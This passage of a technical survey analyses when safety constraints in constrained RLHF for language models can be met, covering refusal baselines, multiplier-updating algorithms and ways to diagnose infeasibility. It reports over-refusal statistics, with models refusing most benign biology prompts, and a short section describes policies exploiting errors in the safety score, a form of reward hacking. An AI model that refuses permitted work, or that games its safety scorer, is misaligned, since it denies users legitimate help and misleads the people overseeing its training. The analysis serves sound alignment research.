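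Du and colleagues make the refusal argument by pointing to a model that refuses harmful questions and is less helpful as a result. Wachi and colleagues make it too, noting that such policies are easy to obtain if one ignores usefulness. Du and colleagues also assume that the developer knows a number at least as large as the general bound on the multiplier. One could compute this number from the refusing model's slack, its objective value, and the highest possible reward, but they tune it by experiment.

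### The condition as printed

Two of these five papers print a condition that does not require positive slack.

| Source | Condition as printed | Average slack it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | $\mathbb{E}[h_j] > 0$ | positive |
| Du and colleagues | $\mathbb{E}[c] < 0$ | positive |
| Li and colleagues | $\mathbb{E}[R_j] \ge \xi$, with $\xi > 0$ | positive |
| Wachi and colleagues | $G - b \ge \xi$, with $\xi \in \mathbb{R}_+$ | zero or more |
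| Liu and colleagues | $J_c \le \epsilon$, with $\epsilon > 0$ | at least $-\epsilon$ |

In the last row, $J_c$ is the average cost minus the limit, so the policy may exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$. The condition only requires that some positive $\epsilon$ exist, and any policy with a finite average cost meets it for a large enough $\epsilon$, so it holds even in infeasible problems. Liu and colleagues almost certainly meant $J_c \le -\epsilon$. The sign matters for their claim that some optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$ reproduces the best constrained value. Because they assume finitely many responses, a feasible problem would have no duality gap even without strict feasibility, but a borderline problem normally has no finite $\lambda^\star$.

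The condition in Wachi and colleagues has a smaller problem. They take $\xi$ from $\mathbb{R}_+$, which must include zero because they also use it for the multiplier, and the multiplier can be zero. With $\xi = 0$, their condition only requires that some policy meet the constraint. But their bound on the multiplier divides by $\xi$, so they must mean a positive number. Both conditions are easy to repair, but anyone who checked a borderline problem against them as printed would wrongly conclude that the theorems apply.

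### When refusing is enough

Consider a policy that answers every prompt with the same refusal $y_0$. Its average slack in constraint $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_x[s_i(x, y_0)] - b_i.$$

If this is positive for every $i$, the problem is strictly feasible. The argument is especially useful when there are several harm constraints, because a refusal contains no insults, reveals no private data, and normally satisfies all the constraints. For per-prompt constraints, the refusal must clear the thresholds on every prompt.

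However, the constraints apply to learned scores, and a refusal that seems safe may not score well. In Safe RLHF, where a positive cost marks an unsafe answer, a good cost model should give most refusals a negative cost. It could still give the wrong cost to refusals of unusual prompts, and annotators may reasonably label a curt refusal as unsafe when the user is in distress. To check for this, the developer only has to score one fixed refusal against each prompt.

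In the running example, prompt 2 has no refusal among its responses, and the best attainable average safety score is 0.25. Adding a refusal with a score of 1 would raise that average to 1. A threshold of 0.3, which no policy could meet before, would then leave a margin of 0.7. If the safety model gave the new refusal a score of −0.5 or less, the best attainable average would stay at 0.25.

The KL penalty doesn't affect whether the refusing policy has slack, but it affects the bound on the multiplier. The penalty for always giving $y_0$ is $\beta$ times the average of $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)$. If the reference policy gives that exact refusal with a probability of one in a million, the penalty is $13.8\beta$. A policy that samples from the refusals the reference policy already gives would usually have a much smaller penalty.

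Refusing may also fail to satisfy the constraint when the developer asks for an improvement on a reference policy that is already safe. In the running example, the reference policy has an average safety score of −0.375 and the highest possible score is 0.25, so the largest possible improvement is 0.625. Suppose the developer trains in rounds, uses each round's model as the next reference, and asks for an improvement of 0.2 each time. If each model just meets its target, the first three rounds are feasible, but the fourth requires a score of 0.425, which no policy can reach.

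### When the constraints also limit refusals

A policy that always refuses violates any constraint that caps refusals of benign requests below 100%. If every prompt were clearly benign or clearly harmful, a policy could prevent harm just as well by refusing only the harmful ones. The difficulty comes from prompts that both legitimate and malicious users send, because the policy receives only the text and cannot distinguish between these users.

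Suppose that 10% of benign requests and 50% of malicious ones use the same ambiguous wordings, and that the policy either refuses or complies. It refuses the ambiguous requests with probability $\rho$, refuses all other malicious requests, and complies with all other benign ones. It then refuses $0.1\rho$ of benign requests and complies with $0.5(1-\rho)$ of malicious ones. A limit of 5% on benign refusals requires $\rho \le 0.5$.

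- If the policy may comply with at most 30% of malicious requests, $\rho$ must be at least 0.4, and the problem is strictly feasible.
- With a limit of 25%, only $\rho = 0.5$ works, and the problem is borderline.
- With a limit of 20%, $\rho$ must be at least 0.6, and the problem is infeasible.

A partial answer that helps legitimate users but omits the dangerous details could make all three strictly feasible.

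Current models can far exceed a sensible limit on refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on 12 benign biology research prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of these 60 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. Over all 180 trials, which also include prompts from outside the benign tier, the rates were 97.2% and 80.6%, so both models must have refused in all 120 of the other trials. Opus therefore refused more benign prompts than Sonnet without refusing more of the others on this benchmark.

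On this sample, Sonnet would meet a requirement of at least 95% refusals outside the benign tier and one of at most 60% within it, but Opus would not meet both. The sample has only twelve prompts, and repeating them adds less information than new prompts would. The results also depend on how the request is framed. Amazon Nova Pro's overall refusal rate was 0.6% with the baseline framing and 86.7% with another.

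A mixture of two models can strictly satisfy a set of safety requirements even when each model alone misses one. Suppose a developer wants at least 95% safe answers to harmful prompts and at most 10% refusals of harmless ones. One model answers every harmful prompt safely but refuses 12% of the harmless ones, and another gives 85% safe answers but refuses only 3%. A policy that randomly sends 70% of requests to the first model and the rest to the second would give 95.5% safe answers and refuse 9.3% of harmless prompts. This mixture is a Slater policy for these two constraints on these prompts, whether or not anyone deploys it.

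A requirement to give useful help in a crisis also rules out the always-refusing policy. If a distressed user asks about overdoses, a harm constraint forbids information about doses and a help constraint forbids a bare refusal. A reply that declines the dosage question, responds to the distress and explains how to reach a crisis line may satisfy both. To establish strict feasibility, the developer has to check that such replies score above both thresholds. The help constraint should average over crisis prompts only, so that high scores on other prompts can't offset low scores on these.

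### Why a set of requirements can be infeasible

The simplest reason that no policy meets every safety constraint is that a threshold is too high. The developer can detect this by testing each constraint alone, and fix it by lowering the threshold or finding better responses.

Mislabelled prompts are harder to spot. If annotators mark a harmless chemistry question as one the model must refuse, a policy can still meet the constraint by refusing it, so the mistake makes the model worse without making the problem infeasible. But if another copy of the question is in the set the model must answer, the two requirements contradict each other. With per-prompt constraints, one such pair makes the problem infeasible. Average constraints can still be met when there are a few such pairs, but the errors are then easier to miss. Lowering the thresholds would hide them further, so the developer should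 correct the labels instead.

Some prompts may have no acceptable answer, which matters mainly when constraints apply to each prompt or response. The cause is sometimes a defect in the safety score. For example, a model that penalises any mention of a sensitive topic might give a low score even to a refusal that names the topic.

The requirements can also contradict each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for contradictions in the specifications developers write to define how a model should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models. One request asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Following this instruction fully would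 mislead the board.

Three language models judged whether five OpenAI models' answers to samples of these requests complied with OpenAI's published Model Spec. One judge, o3, was also one of the five models. By majority vote, all five answers failed or were ambiguous for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests. The share was 5.1% for requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and 9.7% in the range of highest disagreement. The researchers read such cases and found both direct contradictions between principles and unclear wording.

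These percentages are not rates of infeasibility, because a sixth answer might comply where all five failed. The five models come from one company and may share a weakness. The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so even 1.1% is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary use. Still, the failure is harder to attribute to the models when five quite different answers all fail, as in the high-disagreement samples.

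Whether a requirement is feasible can also depend on who interprets it. The three judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). In 49.4% of the scenarios with the highest disagreement, each of the five answers drew an objection from at least one judge, so a developer who required approval from all three would have found no acceptable answer.

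A specification can contradict itself and still produce constraints that some policy meets. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms have to settle conflicts between principles on their own, which gives them considerable discretion over how they rank answers. If the developer then fits a single safety score to those rankings, the contradiction probably becomes noise in the score, and a policy may easily meet a threshold on the average score. Giving each principle its own score and constraint makes infeasibility more likely, but also makes the conflict visible.

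### Arguments that no model can be safe on every prompt

According to some theoretical arguments, no language model can be safe on every prompt. One kind treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a harmful one. Suppose the harmful component starts with a weight of one in a million, and an attacker can write sentences that are each twice as likely under the harmful component as under the well-behaved one. Each sentence doubles the odds that the text comes from the harmful component, so after 20 sentences the two are about equally likely, and a longer prompt makes the harmful one dominate.

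This argument assumes that the harmful component always keeps some weight in the mixture, that the two components can be distinguished by their text, and that the attacker can write a prompt as long as necessary. A developer can limit prompt length, or train the model to respond differently to the attacker's text, in which case the mixture may no longer describe the model.

Another argument relies on computability theory. No algorithm can decide for every program whether running it will cause a given kind of harm, so no filter can correctly classify every response that contains code. This result assumes programs have unlimited running time and memory, and it only rules out filters that make no mistakes in either direction. A filter that blocks all code it can't verify would let no harmful code through but would also block some harmless code.

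Neither argument rules out a policy that refuses every prompt. Its answer is always the same, so an attacker can't change it, and the answer contains no code. The arguments therefore concern how safe a useful model can be, and they don't show that a constraint on harm alone lacks a strictly feasible policy. They matter more when the developer also requires helpful answers or limits refusals.

### Testing feasibility before training

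The most direct test ignores the reward and the KL penalty and maximises the smallest average slack. The developer collects candidate responses to each prompt, scores them on every constraint, and solves

$$\max_{\pi,\, t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, h_i(x,y) \ge t \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is a probability distribution over the candidates for prompt $x$. This is a linear programme. Huang and colleagues scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts for their dual calculation, and a batch of that size gives 128,000 probabilities, which standard solvers can handle. With one average constraint, the developer can simply pick the safest candidate for each prompt.

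A second option is to train a model for safety alone. If its average slack on new prompts exceeds the sampling error, then at least one policy that the model's weights can express is strictly feasible. The linear programme can't establish this. With several constraints, training has to favour whichever one has the least slack at the time, because improving one score may lower another. The evaluation must also measure average slack. Wachi and colleagues, for example, trained a safety-only model and reported how often GPT-4 judged its answers to 83 risky prompts safer than the original model's, but a model can win most such comparisons and still miss a threshold.

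| Test | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score one refusal on every prompt | Always refusing is strictly feasible | This refusal is not enough |
| Maximise the smallest slack over sampled responses | Some mixture of the samples is strictly feasible | No mixture of these samples is |
| Train for safety alone | A model of this kind is strictly feasible | This training run did not find such a model |

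All of these results are for the learned scores and the tested prompts, and errors in either can use up a small margin.

Some evidence suggests that calculations on sampled responses carry over to trained models. Huang and colleagues chose eight required improvements between −1.4 and 5.4, predicted the safety gain at the multiplier for each, and then trained models with those multipliers. The predictions were close to the measured gains, and the models nearly met the constraints. Such predictions are useful for planning, but nearly meeting a constraint doesn't prove that it is feasible.

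Failing to find a safe response proves much less than finding one. If the reference policy gives a safe response to some prompt 1% of the time, 128 samples will all be unsafe with probability $0.99^{128}$, or about 28%. Finding no safe response in 128 samples only implies, with 95% confidence, that the policy gives a safe response less than about 2.3% of the time.

The problem is worse when every prompt has its own constraint. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a safe response that the reference policy gives 5% of the time. Each prompt then has a 0.14% chance of producing no safe response in 128 independent samples, and the chance that this happens to at least one prompt is about 76%. A developer would probably conclude that the constraints are infeasible even though every prompt has a safe response. Before concluding this, it makes sense to add refusals, human-written answers and answers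 from other models to the candidates for the difficult prompts.

To prove infeasibility, one needs an argument that also covers the responses nobody sampled. With finitely many prompts and responses, the largest possible smallest slack equals

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_y \sum_i w_i\, h_i(x,y)\Big],$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Any weights that make the expectation negative prove that no policy meets all the constraints, provided the inner maximum covers every possible response. The weights also help to locate the problem. If the minimising weights all fall on one constraint, no policy meets that constraint even by itself. If several constraints share the weight, the developer can test each one alone to see whether they are infeasible only in combination.

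For example, with the ambiguous requests and limits of 5% on benign refusals and 20% on compliance with malicious requests, the two slacks are $0.05 - 0.1\rho$ and $0.2 - 0.5(1-\rho)$. Adding five times the first to the second gives $-0.05$ for every $\rho$, so at least one slack is always negative. Refusing other benign requests or answering other malicious ones would only lower this sum. The proof depends on counting every response as either a refusal or compliance, so it would fail if the model could give a useful partial answer that was neither.

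## How multiplier-updating algorithms behave when slack is small or absent

A developer who skips these tests can start training straight away and let the algorithm search for the multiplier. Most constrained alignment methods search with a loop of three steps:

1. Hold $\lambda$ constant and train the policy to increase its reward plus $\lambda$ times its slack, less the KL penalty.
2. Sample responses from the new policy and measure its average slack $\hat h$.
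3. Replace $\lambda$ with $[\lambda - \eta\,\hat h]_+$, where $\eta > 0$ is a step size and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero.

When the policy violates the constraint, slack is negative and $\lambda$ rises, so the next round of training puts more weight on safety. Positive slack lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. If the first step finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ exactly, that policy's slack is the slope of the dual function, so the loop is gradient descent on that function.

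Safe RLHF brought this loop to language models. Du and colleagues describe it as treating $r - \lambda c$ as a single reward, training on it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, and changing $\lambda$ by subgradient descent. Li and colleagues sort Safe RLHF and its successors by how much work goes into the first step. Safe RLHF makes only a few policy updates per change in $\lambda$, so the reward changes before the policy has fully adapted to it. Zhang and colleagues train the policy almost to convergence before each change. Huang and colleagues use the closed form for the best policy to settle $\lambda$ before training anything.

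### The loop in the two-prompt example

The two-prompt example shows what the loop does when the first step is exact and there is no sampling noise. In the table, the loop starts from $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 1$. Each entry gives $\lambda$, followed by the amount by which the policy for that $\lambda$ misses the threshold.

| Threshold $b$ | After 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
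| 0 | 1.9 (0.011) | 2.0 (0.000) | 2.0 (0.000) |
| 0.249 | 3.1 (0.104) | 6.8 (0.020) | 11.1 (0.002) |
| 0.25 (borderline) | 3.1 (0.105) | 6.9 (0.020) | 11.6 (0.002) |
| 0.3 (infeasible) | 3.4 (0.139) | 10.1 (0.054) | 55 (0.050) |

With a threshold of 0, $\lambda$ settles quickly. With a threshold of 0.249, its target is 13.0, and $\lambda$ is still well short of that after 1,000 updates. Near the target, each update multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta D''$, which is about 0.75 for the threshold of 0 and 0.9995 for 0.249. Halving the error therefore takes about 1,400 updates with the threshold of 0.249. At the borderline threshold, $\lambda$ has no target and keeps growing, roughly like the logarithm of the number of updates.

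This slowness does little harm by itself. After 1,000 updates, the policies for thresholds of 0.249 and 0.25 miss them by about 0.002, which few developers would care about.

A larger step size is a risky remedy because $\lambda$ can overshoot, and a small margin makes the overshoot slow to correct. A large violation can raise $\lambda$ sharply in one update, but the slack that lowers it again never exceeds the best available margin. With a threshold of 0.249 and $\eta = 100$, for example, the first update sends $\lambda$ from 0 to 106. No policy has more than 0.001 of slack, so each later update lowers $\lambda$ by at most 0.1, and $\lambda$ needs over 900 updates to come back down.

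Noise has a similar effect. If each measurement uses 128 randomly drawn prompts with one response each, the standard error is 0.07 to 0.08. With $\eta = 1$, $\lambda$ then fluctuates by about 0.1 around its target when the threshold is 0, but by two or three units when the threshold is 0.249, because the dual function is so flat there that the updates barely correct $\lambda$. The policy changes much less. Between $\lambda = 10$ and $\lambda = 16$, the probability of the first response to prompt 2 falls only from 1.8% to 0.1%.

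In the infeasible case, every policy misses the threshold by at least 0.05, so every update raises $\lambda$ by at least $0.05\,\eta$ and $\lambda$ never stops growing. The same holds for any single constraint that no policy can meet. It happens however well the first step works, since a badly trained policy only violates the constraint by more.

The multiplier $\lambda$ can rise much faster when the algorithm stores $\log \lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, as Li and colleagues do to keep the multiplier positive. They apply the measured slack to $\log\lambda$ with a step size of 0.5, so a constant violation of 0.05 would double $\lambda$ about every 28 updates.

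### Several constraints that no policy can meet together

When several constraints cannot all be met, there are many ways to fall short, and the loop leads to one of them. Let $v^\star$ be the shortest vector of violations $v$ for which some policy has an average slack of at least $-v_i$ in every constraint $i$, where the length $\|v\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares. This vector is zero if and only if the problem is feasible. Suppose that there are finitely many prompts and responses, that the reference policy can give every response, that the first step is exact, and that $\lambda$ starts at zero. Then in an infeasible problem $\lambda$ grows in the direction of $v^\star$, and the average violations of the policies used converge to $v^\star$.

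The proof needs a lower and an upper bound on the growth of $\lambda$. For the lower bound, every policy satisfies

$$\sum_i v_i^\star\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[h_i] \le -\|v^\star\|^2,$$

since otherwise mixing a little of $\pi$ into the policy that achieves $v^\star$ would give a shorter vector of violations. Each update therefore raises $\sum_i v_i^\star \lambda_i$ by at least $\eta\,\|v^\star\|^2$.

For the upper bound, the policy $\pi_t$ is the best one for the current multipliers $\lambda_t$, so it does at least as well on the Lagrangian as the policy that achieves $v^\star$. Its weighted slack is then at least $-\sum_i \lambda_{t,i} v_i^\star$ minus a constant. Expanding the square of the update gives

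$$\|\lambda_{t+1}\|^2 \le \big(\|\lambda_t\| + \eta\,\|v^\star\|\big)^2 + C$$

for some constant $C$. As $\lambda$ gets longer, $C$ matters less and less, and the length grows by barely more than $\eta\,\|v^\star\|$ per update. A vector that gains at least $\eta\,\|v^\star\|$ per update along $v^\star$, and hardly more than that in total length, must end up pointing along $v^\star$. So $\lambda_T/(\eta T)$ converges to $v^\star$ as the number of updates $T$ grows.

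Finally, $\lambda_T$ is at least $-\eta$ times the sum of all the slacks so far, so the average violation in each constraint is at most $\lambda_{T,i}/(\eta T)$, which tends to $v_i^\star$. No policy has a shorter vector of violations than $v^\star$, so the averages converge to $v^\star$. This result is about the average over all the policies and doesn't show that the last one has these violations. It also doesn't cover a language model whose first step is far from exact.

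In the earlier example, one response has slacks of 1 and −2 and the other has −2 and 1. The shortest violation is 0.5 in each constraint, so whatever the rewards, both multipliers rise by about $0.5\,\eta$ per update and the average policy approaches an equal mixture. If the first response earns 2 more in reward and the reference policy gives the two equally often, both multipliers keep rising, but the gap between them settles with the first 2/3 below the second, which exactly cancels the reward advantage.

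The units of the safety scores affect how the violation is split between the constraints. If the developer multiplies the second safety score and its threshold by ten, the same policies are acceptable, but the violations, measured in the original units, go from 0.5 each to about 0.99 in the first constraint and 0.01 in the second. Making the second multiplier's step size 100 times larger would have the same effect. A developer who runs this loop on an infeasible problem therefore chooses a compromise between the constraints by how they scale the scores, probably without meaning to.

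### Oscillation in feasible problems

The loop can fail to settle even when the problem is feasible. In the earlier example with no KL penalty, one response has reward 1 and slack −1, and the other has reward 0 and slack 1. Always giving the second response leaves a slack of 1, so the problem is comfortably feasible, and the optimal multiplier is 0.5. If the loop starts at $\lambda = 0.4$ with $\eta = 0.2$, the best policy always gives the first response, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.6. The best policy then always gives the second response, so $\lambda$ falls back to 0.4 and the cycle repeats. Averaged over time, the policies give each response equally often, which is optimal. But training has to stop at one of these policies, which will always give either the unsafe response or the unhelpful one.

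Gradual policy updates don't remove the problem. Li and colleagues give a standard example in which one player changes $x$ to increase $\sigma x y$ and the other changes $y$ to decrease it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, each round multiplies the distance between $(x, y)$ and the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2}$, so the point spirals outwards. With $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, the distance doubles about every 140 rounds.

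A KL penalty pulls the policy back and can stop the spiral, but only if the steps are small enough. In a second example from the same paper, one response has reward 1 and slack −0.7, and the other has reward 0 and slack 0.3. The reference policy gives the first response 30% of the time, which meets the constraint exactly and is also the optimum, with a multiplier of 1. Because the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty is only 0.05, the best policy is very sensitive to $\lambda$, giving the first response 76% of the time at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 5% of the time at $\lambda = 1.1$. With step sizes of 0.6 for both policy and multiplier, the plain method kept oscillating. Optimising the policy exactly before each multiplier update wouldn't have helped at this step size, since near the optimum each update would multiply the error in $\lambda$ by −1.5. With a multiplier step below 0.4, the exact version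 would have converged. The Slater margin here is 0.3, so the oscillation comes from the step size and the weak KL penalty, not from a lack of slack.

Li and colleagues propose optimistic updates, which extrapolate from the last two measurements. In their language-model experiment, the third step of the loop uses $2\hat h_t - \hat h_{t-1}$ in place of $\hat h_t$. If the slack has just improved from −0.2 to −0.1, the extrapolated value is zero and $\lambda$ doesn't change, whereas the plain update would raise it further and probably overshoot. Extrapolating damps oscillation, but it can't help with infeasibility. Once the slack is stuck at −0.05, the extrapolated value is also −0.05, and $\lambda$ rises as fast as under the plain update.

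They tested this on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The plain method ended up less safe, while the optimistic one met the constraint and earned more reward. Since the optimistic run met the constraint, infeasibility can't have caused the plain run's failure. However, the researchers deliberately chose large steps to make the plain method unstable. Their policy learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ is about 17 times the rate Peng and colleagues used to train Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B. The experiment therefore shows that optimism helps when the steps are too large, but a developer might do as well with smaller ones.

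### Where the Slater margin enters the guarantees

Because the loop can circle, many convergence theorems cover only the average of the policies it produces. Applying such a theorem to a language model means keeping every version and picking one at random for each request. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice, so any single version may violate it badly. Most developers deploy the final policy, for which convergence is harder to prove.

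| | Feasibility assumption | Range for $\lambda$ | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | strictly feasible policy and a known bound $\rho$ | 0 to $2\rho$ | random choice among all versions |
| Li and colleagues | slack of at least $\xi > 0$ in every constraint | no upper limit needed | final |
| Lu and colleagues | slack $\zeta_i > 0$ in each constraint $i$ | 0 to a multiple of $1/\zeta_i$ | final |

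All three assume strict feasibility, so none of their guarantees applies to a borderline or infeasible problem.

In the method of Du and colleagues, $\rho$ must be at least the general bound on the multiplier. The range extends to $2\rho$ because the proof uses a value above the optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$. Let $g$ be the average policy's violation. For any fixed $\lambda$ in the range, the loop guarantees that the average policy's loss in the objective, relative to the constrained optimum, plus $\lambda g$ is at most some error $E$. Violating the constraint by $g$ can improve the objective over the constrained optimum by at most $\lambda^\star g \le \rho g$. Setting $\lambda = 2\rho$ gives $2\rho g - \rho g \le E$, so $g \le E/\rho$. If the range ended at $\rho$, the two terms could cancel and the argument would not bound $g$.

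The margin affects how long training must run. After $K$ rounds, and leaving aside errors from limited data, the bound on lost objective is proportional to $\lambda_1/\sqrt{K}$, where $\lambda_1$ is the starting multiplier. The bound on the violation is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\rho\sqrt{K}}\left(\frac{(\lambda_1 - 2\rho)^2}{\lambda_1} + \lambda_1\right).$$

If $\lambda_1 = \rho$, the violation bound doesn't depend on $\rho$, but the bound on lost objective grows in proportion to it. If $\lambda_1$ stays at 1, the bound on lost objective doesn't depend on $\rho$, but the violation bound grows when $\rho$ is large. In either case, keeping both bounds fixed requires the number of rounds $K$ to grow like $\rho^2$. In the two-prompt example with a threshold of 0.249, $\rho$ could be 15 if one knew the optimal value, but the figure one can compute in advance is about 1,720. Using 1,720 instead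 of 15 multiplies the required number of rounds, each of which involves training a model, by about 13,000.

Du and colleagues don't run the algorithm this way, and nobody would. They trained most of the models they tested with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. For another version, they started from the model trained with $\lambda = 2$ and then updated the multiplier using a published cost model. This improved its scores with less than an hour of extra training. These results support the training objective more than the theorem about the loop.

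Lu and colleagues study constrained Markov decision processes, not language models, and reward the policy for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. To stabilise $\lambda$, they subtract a small fraction $\eta\mu$ of it at each update. Once $\lambda$ has settled, the algorithm trains a fresh policy for that value and returns only that policy.

Their $\zeta_i$ set the range for the multipliers, so the algorithm needs a lower bound on each slack before it starts. The same quantities determine how much measurement errors matter. For the version without the extra shrinking of $\lambda$, they prove that after $T$ updates

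$$D(\bar\lambda_T) - D^\star \le \frac{\|\lambda^\star\|^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{|\Lambda|}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t,$$

where $\bar\lambda_T$ is the average multiplier, $\delta_t$ is the error in the slack at update $t$, and $|\Lambda|$ is the size of the range, which is proportional to one over the smallest $\zeta_i$. If that slack is ten times smaller, the same errors count ten times as much, and the largest value that the first term can take is 100 times larger.

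The amount of computation also depends on how much policy training the algorithm does between changes in $\lambda$. To guarantee a final policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal and within $\epsilon$ of meeting every constraint, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ policy-gradient evaluations if it nearly solves for the policy each time. With a single policy step per change, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$, or $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ if the policy starts close to the best one for the initial $\lambda$. Ignoring logarithms, making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the computation by 100, 100,000 or about 3,200, respectively. One policy step can be enough because it reduces the policy's distance from its current target by a fixed factor, so the policy stays close to the target if $\lambda$ changes slowly enough. This requires a tiny step size for $\lambda$. All these rates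 omit constants that depend on the margins, so they don't show how the computation grows as a problem approaches the borderline.

Li and colleagues state the strongest result, that the final policy and multiplier of their optimistic method approach the optimum with the error shrinking by a fixed factor $\rho < 1$ (unrelated to the bound $\rho$ above) at every step. This result shouldn't count as established. The factor does not depend on the Slater margin or the starting value of $\lambda$, yet each update lowers $\lambda$ by at most the slack divided by $2\eta_\lambda$, where $\eta_\lambda$ is a constant that sets the step size. No fixed factor below 1 is compatible with this limit if $\lambda$ starts high enough, because $\lambda$ then falls by a small fixed amount at each step rather than a fixed fraction of its distance from the optimum. In the two-prompt example with a threshold of 0.249,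 their suggested constant is $\eta_\lambda = 6$, and moving from $\lambda = 20$ to 13 would take at least 84,000 updates.

The proof contains a matching error. One lemma multiplies a lower bound by $1 - 1/\delta$ and keeps the direction of the inequality, which is valid only if $\delta \ge 1$. The theorem's constants correspond to $\delta = 1/4$, so the factor is −3. The method may well converge, as it did in their examples, but perhaps at a rate that depends on the margin. Lu and colleagues note a related weakness in an earlier result by Ding and colleagues, whose geometric rate for the final policy depends on constants that may be unbounded.

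The extension of the theorem to policies with trained weights relies on the same lemma and has an error term that grows like $1/p_{\min}^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any response. A response of 100 tokens that each have probability 1/2 already has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the guarantee would be empty for a language model even if the lemma were correct.

### Reading a training run

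A developer can't tell from a long rise in $\lambda$ alone whether the constraints are infeasible. In the two-prompt example, $\lambda$ climbs from about 3 to about 7 between the 10th and the 100th update when the threshold is 0.249, and from about 3 to about 10 when it is 0.3, although only the second problem is infeasible. A rising $\lambda$ only means that the measured slack is still negative, which can also happen because the policy's learning rate is too low, the model is stuck in a poor region of its weights, or the samples give a biased estimate of the slack. With RePO's rectified cost, $\lambda$ never falls by design, so a rise has no diagnostic value.

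A steady $\lambda$ doesn't prove feasibility. If the algorithm caps $\lambda$, it can level off at the cap even when no policy meets the constraint. The shrinking term of Lu and colleagues also makes $\lambda$ level off. With $\mu = 0.01$, the multiplier in the two-prompt example settles at about 7 when the threshold is 0.3 and at about 4.8 when it is 0.249. The resulting policies miss their thresholds by 0.07 and 0.05, even though some policy meets the second. In their theory, this remaining violation disappears because $\mu$ shrinks along with the target error.

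The violation is more informative than the multiplier. If it keeps shrinking towards zero as $\lambda$ rises, the problem is probably feasible or borderline. If it levels off at a clearly positive value while $\lambda$ keeps rising, infeasibility becomes much more likely. With the sampling noise assumed earlier, though, a persistent violation of 0.05 is smaller than the standard error of one batch, so the developer would have to average about seven batches before it reached two standard errors. Distinguishing a threshold of 0.249 from one of 0.25 this way would take over two million responses.

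Oscillation differs from infeasibility, at least in simple cases, because the slack keeps changing sign and its average over a long window is close to zero. Cutting the step size for $\lambda$ should shrink the swings in a feasible problem, but in an infeasible one it only slows the growth of $\lambda$.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is a less reliable sign because it does not always grow with $\lambda$. In the two-prompt example, it first falls from 0.22 with no constraint to 0.16 at a threshold of 0, because safety and reward initially pull the policy in opposite directions. It then rises to 0.44 at a threshold of 0.2 and levels off at 0.69. In a language model, the final level could be much higher because the reference policy rarely gives any one exact response.

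An infeasible run should also drift towards refusing everything if a refusal is the safest response to most prompts, because a large enough $\lambda$ makes the cost outweigh the reward. But excessive refusals can have other causes. SafeDPO, which has no multiplier, refused more harmless prompts than Safe RLHF, so a developer who sees many refusals should check the safety labels and the cost model as well as $\lambda$.

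A large multiplier also rewards small errors in the safety score, so the policy may learn to score better on the safety model without becoming safer. The usual sign would be a widening gap between that model's verdicts and those of an independent judge. Peng and colleagues' results for Alpaca-7B partly fit this pattern. Before training, the share of answers that passed the cost model was 20 percentage points higher than the share that GPT-4o judged safe. The gap was 39 points after Safe RLHF and 24 after RePO. The average constraint was feasible in this experiment, so such a gap is not evidence of infeasibility. It might not show that the policy exploited the cost model's errors either, since a stricter judge could fail many answers that only just satisfy the cost model.

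With several constraints, the multipliers give a more direct test. In an infeasible problem, the weights obtained by dividing $\lambda$ by the sum of its entries approach $v^\star$ divided by the sum of its entries. Under the limiting weights, every policy has negative weighted slack, which is the proof of infeasibility from the feasibility tests. In the example of the two conflicting responses, the weights are one half each and both responses have a weighted slack of −0.5. The developer can check whether the weights from a suspicious run give such a proof, using as many candidate responses to each prompt as possible.

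## Fixed penalties and augmented Lagrangians

A multiplier that would otherwise rise forever stops if the algorithm caps it at some number $\Lambda$. For any one policy, the worst multiplier between 0 and $\Lambda$ is 0 if the policy meets the constraint and $\Lambda$ if it doesn't, so

$$\min_{0 \le \lambda \le \Lambda} \big(f(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\big) = f(\pi) - \Lambda \max\big(-\mathbb{E}_\pi[h],\, 0\big).$$

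The right-hand side is the objective minus $\Lambda$ times the violation. Because the multipliers range over a bounded set, by Sion's theorem we can swap the maximum over policies and the minimum over multipliers. A capped multiplier method and a fixed penalty of weight $\Lambda$ therefore have the same solution, which exists even if no policy meets the threshold.

If some optimal multiplier lies below the cap, the cap changes nothing. Otherwise the solution is the tilted policy at $\lambda = \Lambda$. In the two-prompt example with the infeasible threshold of 0.3, the cap decides everything:

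| Cap $\Lambda$ | Comply with prompt 1 | First response to prompt 2 | Average safety score | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% | −0.41 | 0.81 |
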